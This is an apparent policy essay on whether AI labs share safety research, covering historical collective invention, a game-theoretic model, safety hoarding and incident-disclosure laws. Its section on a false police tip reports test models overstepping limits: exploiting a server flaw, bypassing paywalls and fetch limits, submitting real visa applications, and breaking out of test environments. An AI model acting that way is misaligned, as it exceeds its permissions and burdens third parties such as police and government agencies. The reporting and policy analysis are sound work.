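The economic historian Robert Allen found such a case in Cleveland, an iron district in the north of England. Nuvolari summarises Allen's findings in *Open source software development*. Between 1850 and 1875, firms that built a new blast furnace revealed its design and performance at engineers' meetings and in journals, and the next firm to build one made it a little taller or ran it a little hotter. The furnaces gradually came to burn less fuel. Allen called this process collective invention.

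Sharing methods was profitable in Cleveland for local reasons. Nobody had a good theory of how a blast furnace worked, so everyone depended on other people's experience. Consulting engineers moved from firm to firm and wanted future clients to know about their successes. Most furnace owners also owned ore mines or had mining rights in the district, and better furnaces anywhere nearby made the ore more valuable.

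Von Hippel doubts that the ironmasters were as generous as this suggests. He thinks they may have been trading know-how in private and publishing only what had lost its value. The written record would not show whether they were. The same doubt applies to an AI lab's papers.

Better evidence comes from Cornwall, where copper and tin mines needed steam engines to pump out water and had to import expensive coal by sea. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) begins with James Watt, whose patented engine used far less coal than earlier ones. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of what the mines saved on fuel. They also refused to license the patent to Cornish engineers who had their own improvements. Some mines installed pirate engines, and the partners won the resulting lawsuit in 1799. When the patent expired a year later, Cornish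 mines stopped ordering from them.

For a decade afterwards the mines enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which printed each engine's design and performance. Performance was measured as "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. Watt's best design had reached 26 million. According to an 1844 treatise, average duty had risen from 28 million in 1821 to over 50 million, and the best engines had passed 100 million.

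Cornish engineers also largely gave up patents. By Nuvolari's count, their share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% over the next forty years, when Cornwall was building some of the best engines in the world. Mine owners and fellow engineers disliked patented designs and avoided them. They even avoided the engine James Sims patented in 1841, which soon ranked second in the published reports.

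The engines' buyers started the *Reporter*, not the engineers who competed to design them. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Good engineers gained too, because the journal advertised their work. Big customers of AI labs could do something similar by publishing how often each lab's models fail for them, with or without the labs' approval. The labs' owners have less reason to do as the Cornish investors did, because most have invested far more in one lab than in the others.

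The *Reporter* continued until 1904, but average duty slowly declined after the 1850s, when Cornish mining went into recession and the mines built fewer new engines to experiment on.

### When sharing stops paying

Economists usually assume that an inventor who tells rivals how to cut costs will lose money, because the rivals then cut prices. Bessen and Nuvolari explain in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* why this needn't happen while a new technology is still replacing an old one.

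Suppose a yard of cloth costs ten cents to weave by hand and six by power loom, but few people know how to run power looms. Handweavers then supply most of the cloth, so the price stays near ten cents. A mill that shows its neighbour how to cut the cost to five cents loses nothing, since both mills can already sell all the cloth they make at the handweavers' price, and it may get an improvement in return. Once power looms have driven out the handweavers, the price falls towards the mills' own costs, and keeping an improvement secret becomes one of the few ways a mill can earn more than its neighbour.

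American weaving fits this pattern well. In 1817 William Gilmour built the loom that came to dominate the industry. He did not patent it, and he charged another mechanic $10 for the drawings. The Boston Manufacturing Company did patent its looms, but earned only $8,354 from licences between 1817 and 1823. It paid $718,000 in dividends over the same period, largely from making cloth, and it stopped licensing. By 1835 a weaver needed 8.3 minutes to make a yard of coarse cloth that had taken 39.6 minutes by hand. Power looms had eliminated their competition by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

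The makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel that American railways wanted for rails, shared their methods under a contract. From 1866, a patent pool gave each licensee the plans for a mill and required it to open its own plant to the pool. The leading engineers also met often as friends, and one of them recalled that "What each of us knew was common to all." In ten years, the price of steel rail, less the cost of its pig iron, fell by 78%. In 1877, steel passed half of the American rail market, and the mills formed a new pool that kept its patents for existing producers. Until then, the contract and these friendships had worked together, so legal agreements do not always make people guarded.

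AI labs may be in the early period, when rivals still share their methods. If most of a lab's growth comes from work that people used to do without AI, and a shortage of chips limits how many customers it can serve, then it loses little when a rival's model becomes safer. When labs can grow only by taking customers from one another, they will have more reason to keep useful methods to themselves. Bessen and Nuvolari acknowledge that other factors affect sharing, and three cases can't establish a general law, but the cases give anyone relying on the labs' present habits a reason to ask how long those habits will last.

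### Physicians against patents

Unlike the magicians and chefs in the previous section, physicians break a norm if they keep all their methods to themselves. In its first code of ethics, adopted in 1847, the American Medical Association (AMA) declared it "derogatory to professional character" for a physician to patent a surgical instrument or a medicine. Physicians expected one another to publish new treatments and accept reputation as their reward. Strandburg's *Derogatory to Professional Character?* traces what became of this norm.

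It took shape during a quarrel over ether. In the autumn of 1846 the dentist William Morton showed surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital that a patient who inhaled his secret preparation felt no pain. The hospital wouldn't adopt it as standard practice until Morton revealed that it was ether. But he and the chemist Charles Jackson had already applied for a patent on its use in surgery, and Morton asked surgeons for a quarter of their fees. Most of them ignored the patent and used ether anyway.

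Many physicians still thought Morton deserved credit, and some raised money for him on the understanding that he had given up the patent. He lost physicians' support after he sued the New York Eye Infirmary. A court struck down the patent in 1862, and in 1864 the AMA opposed his request for compensation from Congress. Physicians would reward an inventor with fame or tolerate a patent he didn't enforce, but they wouldn't let him have royalties as well as fame.

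The norm broke down for drugs when physicians stopped being the main inventors. Pharmaceutical companies sought their reward in sales rather than in physicians' good opinion, so physicians could not enforce the norm against them. In 1955 the AMA allowed its members to patent drugs and devices. The norm survived for surgical procedures, which physicians continued to invent themselves.

The norm faced its hardest test in the 1990s, when several eye surgeons were working on a way to remove cataracts without stitches. One of them, Samuel Pallin, patented a particular shape of incision, demanded royalties from colleagues, and sued Jack Singer, who refused to pay. Medical associations backed Singer and lobbied Congress to ban such patents. The biopharmaceutical industry objected, and Congress compromised in 1996. A surgeon can still patent a procedure, but can't get damages or a court order against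 a medical practitioner who uses it.

The law arrived almost 150 years after the norm and supported it without replacing it. The law is also weaker than the norm, because it contains exceptions that surgeons could have exploited. Yet by the time Strandburg wrote, courts had published only one opinion interpreting its scope. She attributes there being so few rulings to physicians' fear of what colleagues would think. A legislature could similarly protect AI labs that use each other's safety methods in good faith, without ordering any lab to share.

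Strandburg suggests that physicians oppose patents on things they can both invent and use without much help from outsiders. Labs are similar, because they mostly use their safety techniques on their own models and don't sell them separately. But a physician who publishes a new operation gets the credit personally, while at a lab the researcher gets most of the credit and the employer decides whether to publish.

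### A model of the choice

Von Hippel's explanation of know-how trading can be expressed in simple algebra. Let R be what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm when its rival has it too, and ΔR the extra value of having it exclusively. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. Each ends up with R + ΔR if neither shares, and 2R if both do. If only one shares, it is left with R and its rival has 2R + ΔR.

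Trading therefore leaves both firms better off only if R is larger than ΔR. Suppose, for illustration, that R = 7 and ΔR = 4. A firm then loses 4 by sharing a secret and gains 7 by receiving one. Each cell gives the results relative to no trade, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | 3, 3 | −4, 7 |
| Lab A withholds | 7, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gains 4 by withholding, whatever the other does, so two labs that meet only once will both withhold and get nothing. The aerospace engineers' silence before a big contract is a different problem, because the contract temporarily raised ΔR above R. Trading then no longer benefited even firms that trusted each other completely.

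Labs that expect to meet again have more to lose by cheating. Suppose each shares as long as the other does, and stops for good once it notices a breach. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to a lab today of one unit of gain in the next round. A lab that always shares gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that cheats gets 7 once and then nothing. Sharing is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, so δ must be at least (7 − 3)/(7 − 0), or about 0.57.

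That assumes the victim notices at once. If the victim notices with probability q in each round, the cheat may collect 7 more than once before anyone shuts it out. Its expected total is 7/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and the threshold becomes 4/(4 + 3q).

| Chance of noticing a breach in each round | Lowest discount factor at which sharing holds | Rounds a lab must expect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
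| 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 14.3 |

In the last column, labs discount the future only because the exchange might end. If there is a 20% chance after each round that it ends because one lab has pulled so far ahead that it no longer needs its rivals' help, δ can't exceed 0.8. Sharing still holds if labs always notice cheating, but not if they notice it only a quarter of the time. A known end would be worse, because no lab would have a reason to share in the last round. Nobody could then punish a breach in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

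Shorter rounds would help sustain sharing. If the race has an even chance of ending within a year, labs that exchange methods once a year have a δ of at most 0.5 and will not share. If they exchange them monthly, δ rises to about 0.94, enough for any row of the table. But this assumes that labs are as likely to notice a breach in a monthly round as in a yearly one. They probably wouldn't be, because a lab may need months to work out that a rival is holding something back.

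An informal norm also adds gossip and joint punishment to what would otherwise be a series of private bargains. Suppose a lab has four partners, each with an independent 25% chance of noticing a breach. If any partner that notices tells the others, and all four then shut the cheat out, the chance of punishment in a round rises from 25% to 68%, and the threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.66.

Leniency toward cheaters has the opposite effect. If labs keep sending urgent warnings to a rival that has cheated, and those warnings are worth 1 to it in each round, the threshold with perfect detection rises from 0.57 to 0.67. Sharing can still hold if labs are patient enough.

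These thresholds depend on the cost of sharing, and 4 may be an overestimate for some safety work. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies that tell each other about the hazards of dioxin, because an industry can gain from wide knowledge of a danger. A disaster at one AI lab could likewise lead to public anger and regulation that affect all of them. If sharing costs 1, labs that notice a quarter of breaches need a discount factor of only 0.4. For methods that also make models more capable or help attackers, the cost could be well above 4, and if it exceeds 7, sharing isn't worthwhile however patient the labs are.

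### What AI labs share of their own accord

AI labs have published some of their most important safety methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly described how to train a model on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. This approach later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful and less harmful. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from an AI model's judgements of which answers follow the principles better.

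Two years later DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that belongs to none of the American labs' industry groups, wrote in its V3 technical report that it had used the constitutional AI approach, and properly credited Anthropic's paper. This was an easy test of the credit norm, because the method was already public and DeepSeek lost nothing by citing it. DeepSeek's aim was also broader than safety, since it used the method to improve answers that no simple rule can check. Anthropic's 2026 accusation that DeepSeek had secretly trained on Claude's answers concerned something Anthropic had never agreed to share.

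The closest labs have come to a visible trade was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their findings that August.

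Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

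A lab's tests tend to suit its own models, since it has spent months fixing the problems those tests reveal. That makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more convincing, and it makes the faults each company found in the other's models more important than any ranking. The exchange was easy because the models were already on sale, both companies delivered at about the same time, and each could see what the other had done. Neither had to hand over a training method and wait for something in return.

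The two companies weren't otherwise generous with each other. Early that August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The aerospace engineers drew much the same line between ordinary help and anything that might decide who won.

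Labs have also shared arguments and tools. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to catch bad intentions early. The researchers urged developers not to train models in ways that would make this reasoning unreadable. In effect they were proposing a norm, and a lab could have to give something up to follow it. That October Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. Any lab can run it on its own models without telling Anthropic.

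In the clearest example from 2026, a lab shared a lesson rather than a technique. OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, which gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records. The episode caused both companies some embarrassment.

Private talk between safety researchers may matter more than any of this. Many of them have worked at more than one lab, and they meet at the same conferences. Among the steelmakers, plant managers and chief engineers traded the technical know-how. Schrader left top executives out of his survey because his early interviews suggested they didn't take part. If AI labs are similar, the pledges chief executives sign are weak evidence of how much their researchers already tell each other.

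## The case for binding rules: what labs hold back

Steel engineers traded small improvements freely and kept quiet about anything that could win or lose business. People who want binding rules expect AI labs to do the same, and worry that labs will withhold the safety methods most worth sharing. They point out that labs leave some safety research unpublished, that outsiders can't check most promises to share, and that a lab that causes an incident largely decides when to tell anyone.

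### Safety hoarding

The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* uses "safety hoarding" to mean keeping important safety research internal, at least for a while, for commercial or reputational reasons. Its author, who was then in a training programme for safety researchers, is confident that frontier labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why. The post therefore describes possible motives without claiming to show that any lab acted on them.

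Several of these motives are competitive. Corporate customers care about reliability, so a lab that can present itself as the only safe one has a selling point that it would lose by publishing its methods. Safer models are also often more useful. A programming model that cheats, for instance by making the tests pass without fixing the program, is a poor product, and a lab that has learned how to prevent this may not want its rivals to know how. A lab may also hold back a method until safety law gets stricter, so that it can comply at once while others struggle, or wait to announce it until the public cares more about safety.

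The prospect of stricter law gives labs a reason to hoard a safety method until it takes effect, which is awkward for advocates of binding rules. A law that set safety standards without requiring labs to disclose how they met them could make such hoarding more profitable.

Labs also hold back findings to avoid embarrassment. Suppose a lab finds a technique that reliably stops its model from deceiving users but doubles the cost of running it. If the lab publishes the technique and doesn't adopt it, critics will ask why. A lab that discovers a problem it can't solve is in a similar position. French chefs publish their best recipes because they get credit for them, but credit doesn't give labs the same incentive here, because the more important the discovery, the worse the lab looks for not having acted on it.

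Labs may also hold back research for innocent reasons. A good paper takes a lot of work, and researchers under pressure to ship the next model may never find time to write one. Small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Publishing early findings may cause a false alarm. Secrecy can be prudent when a jailbreak still works on a public model, or when research is dual-use, meaning it improves safety but could also raise capabilities or help attackers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

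The post's author thinks lack of time and the incremental nature of the work probably explain most unpublished safety research. That is a large concession, but the main worry remains, since a lab could publish nine minor results and withhold the tenth because it is important.

If labs hoard safety techniques, their rivals release models that are less safe than they could have been, and several teams solve the same problem separately. Academic researchers have to guess what the labs already know, and may neglect an obvious question because they assume a lab has answered it. The post also mentions a possible benefit, which is that a lab that can't borrow its rivals' methods has to build its own safety team. That team may understand the methods better, and paying for it leaves less money for making models more capable.

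### What insiders say

The post's evidence comes mostly from current and former lab employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as abuse and biological weapons, and that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says the company publishes most of its work on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of safety work.

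They would still disagree with Steven Adler, another former employee, who says he met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao grants that he may be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. That fits the embarrassment motive well, although a company might also refuse such papers because it considers them unfinished.

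In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals.

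The embargo covers strategic papers in general, so it doesn't prove that DeepMind hoards safety research. A six-month delay does less harm than permanent secrecy, but it still matters when labs replace their leading models several times a year. The former researchers' remark about Gemini's safety is more troubling than the embargo, because other developers and users most need to know about a safety comparison when a model does badly in it. DeepMind has also published a long paper on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI, which the post cites in the company's favour.

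A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. A lead researcher there said much the same in 2025, and added that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, and neither gave an example of a paper that lost the company business.

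This testimony comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, whom the author happened to reach. It is good evidence that labs leave some safety research unpublished, and fair evidence that fear of bad publicity is sometimes the reason. It doesn't show how much research they withhold or how important that research is. Competition has had this effect in the self-driving car industry, where workers told researchers that their companies guard safety knowledge for commercial advantage.

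Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have become more open about their models' failures. Anthropic publishes a document with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, and in October 2026 it said it was trying to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). These reports describe what went wrong, but a lab can publish many of them without sharing its best remedies.

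Labs may also fail to share safety information because the people who could share it never learn of it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI labs a theory developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters for years, and each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. Part of the theory is structural secrecy, in which a large organisation's division of labour and chain of command keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone deciding to hide it. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often this process ends in disaster. But if they are right about labs, a norm against hoarding would not be enough, because people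 can't feel ashamed of withholding information they never received.

### Promises without proof

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them the next year. In one, the companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

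Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The results therefore involve a good deal of judgement, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the vague wording of the commitments.

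The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

The scores on information sharing varied widely:

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies that scored |
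|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

Every company earned the perfect score by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The score means little, because Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that the consortium's members exchange information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing with government. Both had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models for testing.

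The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership earned most of the points for sharing information about risks. But each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so even if membership had also earned members their points for sharing with one another, it would explain less than seven points of a gap of about 34. The companies that join the Forum were probably larger and more careful to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that joining made them better at keeping promises.

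The more serious objection is that the study measured what companies say in public, when only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that gave the government confidential warnings every week, but never said so publicly, would score zero for sharing with government. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that companies that made their promises in public should be willing to show how they kept them.

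So a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. The study shows that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public could not tell whether they had kept their commitments. It therefore recommends that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and that companies report on their progress after, say, six months. The White House accord of September 2026 partly addresses the problem, since its signatories have agreed to bring in outside auditors. But outsiders still have trouble judging what companies tell one another, which also weakens the Future of Life Institute's marks for information sharing.

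### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

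Anthropic described this and other cases in the report it published two days later. In one kind of case, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on the web-fetching tool Anthropic had given it. Most cases involved what the company calls persistence, meaning Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

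In one example, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Anthropic, when the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the website that normally hosts the real form and submitted it there. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, relays a State Department official's account of a case in which an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems.

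The dates matter more than the damage, which Anthropic called minimal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A test model submits one visa application to the State Department |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false murder tip |
| 23 July | After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic starts to review its test records and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| August | A test model submits 19 more visa applications |
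| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The police were angry that they had not heard about Claude's fake tip for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, 2026). Counted from the day Claude sent the tip, the delay was 81 days. The State Department did not hear about the first visa application for more than four months.

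Defenders of voluntary disclosure can find considerable support in this case. The police would probably never have found out by themselves, since the tip looked like ordinary spam, so a company that cared only about its image could have kept quiet. Anthropic told the police, briefed the White House, notified every agency involved and published a report that was bound to embarrass it. It said it was changing its training, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

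Advocates of binding rules can reply that the police learned of the tip when it suited Anthropic, two days before the company went public. Nineteen of the visa applications came in August, after Anthropic had started looking for this sort of trouble in its cybersecurity tests. If it had found the May application and investigated the cause, it might have prevented the rest.

It is unclear how much a legal deadline would have helped. Some of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the tip, and a deadline that runs from the day of discovery could have shortened only the rest. Most people would not consider an unread tip a serious incident, so a law with a threshold high enough to exclude trivial reports might not have required Anthropic to report it.

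Anthropic's more serious incidents better show what an outsider can add. In July, the company reported three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August while gathering records to hand over to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

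Anthropic had good reason to search thoroughly in July, when the industry was watching, but it still missed a break-in. It found the break-in while preparing the files for outside review. This supports outside review more than deadlines, although no law required Anthropic to agree to the review.

The White House responded to the October report on the day it came out. The administration's AI task force announced that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan notes that its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that ignores the order seems to risk the administration's displeasure, much as it would if it broke a pledge.

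### Sharing without publishing

Defenders of norms reply to nearly all of this evidence that labs could be sharing research without publishing it. Steel managers told one another a great deal that never appeared in a journal, so an observer who counted their papers would have thought them secretive.

There is some evidence that labs already share research informally. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". But the labs have not quite decided to share in such cases, just as a steel firm had not when its production staff gave away its rolling method. Informal diffusion also depends on who knows whom, so it favours labs in San Francisco over those in Paris or Hangzhou.

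The Frontier Model Forum offers a more deliberate channel. Under its March 2025 agreement, member firms share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The post's author points out that the agreement, as publicly described, doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with those capabilities once they arise. A member could warn the others that its model had learned to evade oversight but withhold its method of preventing this, without breaking the agreement.

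Private sharing also works better for some of the reasons labs have for not publishing than for others.

| Why a lab doesn't publish | Would it tell a rival in confidence? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has time to write a paper | Often, because a phone call takes less work |
| The details would help attackers | Often, if it trusts the rival to keep them safe |
| The lab has found a problem it can't solve | Perhaps, because the public won't see it and the rival may know the answer |
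| The remedy works but costs too much to use | Perhaps, but the rival could embarrass the lab by adopting it |
| Safety helps the lab win customers | No, because the rival wants the same customers |
| The method would give the lab a head start under stricter laws | No, for the same reason |
| The research would also make the rival's models more capable | Rarely |

The reply therefore works when safety research goes unpublished for innocent reasons, and partly works when the reason is embarrassment. It does little about competitive hoarding, because a lab that hoards a method mainly wants to keep it from its rivals. If lack of time explains most unpublished safety research, as the post's author thinks, private sharing could in principle reach most of it, though perhaps not the most commercially important methods.

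Even if the Forum's members shared everything with each other, many people would be left out. No Chinese lab belongs to the Forum, and DeepSeek could use Anthropic's constitutional AI approach because Anthropic had published it. Academic researchers can't build on methods that labs share only among themselves. If Anthropic had told OpenAI about the murder tip in confidence, that would not have helped the Philadelphia police.

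Nobody outside the labs can settle how much they share in private, so critics can't infer hoarding from silence. For the same reason, a lab that shares nothing can claim to share a great deal, and people have little information to pass on in the gossip that norms depend on.

### What a duty to share would require

The post suggests a law requiring labs to publish safety research under certain conditions, but its author worries that such a law would be very hard to enforce. Regulators can check an incident report against victims' accounts, but they have nothing similar to check when they suspect a lab of withholding a safety technique.

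A legislature would also have to define safety research. In 2017, researchers devised a method of training models on people's judgements so that AI would do what people want. The method also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the profits paid for more capable models. A duty to publish safety research would have forced labs to give away a commercially valuable technique or encouraged them to call it something other than safety.

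Audits might avoid some of this trouble. The post proposes that independent auditors, bound by confidentiality agreements, see all of a lab's safety research and certify whether it shares the critical parts. The lab would not have to publish everything, but somebody outside it would know what it was holding back. The auditors would need to be expert enough to recognise an important method, and most people with that expertise work for the labs.

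Barkett and colleagues would go further and create an independent investigator modelled on the American board that investigates air crashes. That board answers to neither the airlines nor their regulator, and it publishes its findings in full. They don't think rules alone are enough. Boeing was subject to binding safety rules before two crashes of its 737 MAX killed everyone on board, but the regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Managers at the regulator also overruled their own engineers' objections. A disclosure law for AI could fail in the same way if only the labs' staff could judge whether a lab had complied.

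## What disclosure laws require of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to a public authority. The two state laws also require large developers to publish an account of how they manage risk. None of the three laws requires developers to share effective safety techniques with competitors.

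### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities (European Union, 2024).

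A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code's safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the deadline runs from when a company learns that its model played a part in an incident. The company then has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

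The first report covers what happened, who suffered and what the company is doing about it. The company can supply the cause later, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This addresses one of the industry's complaints about reporting rules. The Frontier Model Forum warned that reports are unreliable when companies must submit findings before they can finish investigating. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

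It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But the law firm Latham & Watkins says in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) interprets "serious incident" for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

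Companies have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change that date. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this threat is new in connection with actual incidents.

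The regulator has few staff to exercise these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100. They wrote the chapter for five to fifteen companies, and warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Forum also points out that a duty to report does not give anybody the capacity to act on the reports.

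### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to the larger companies.

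The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control.
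3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

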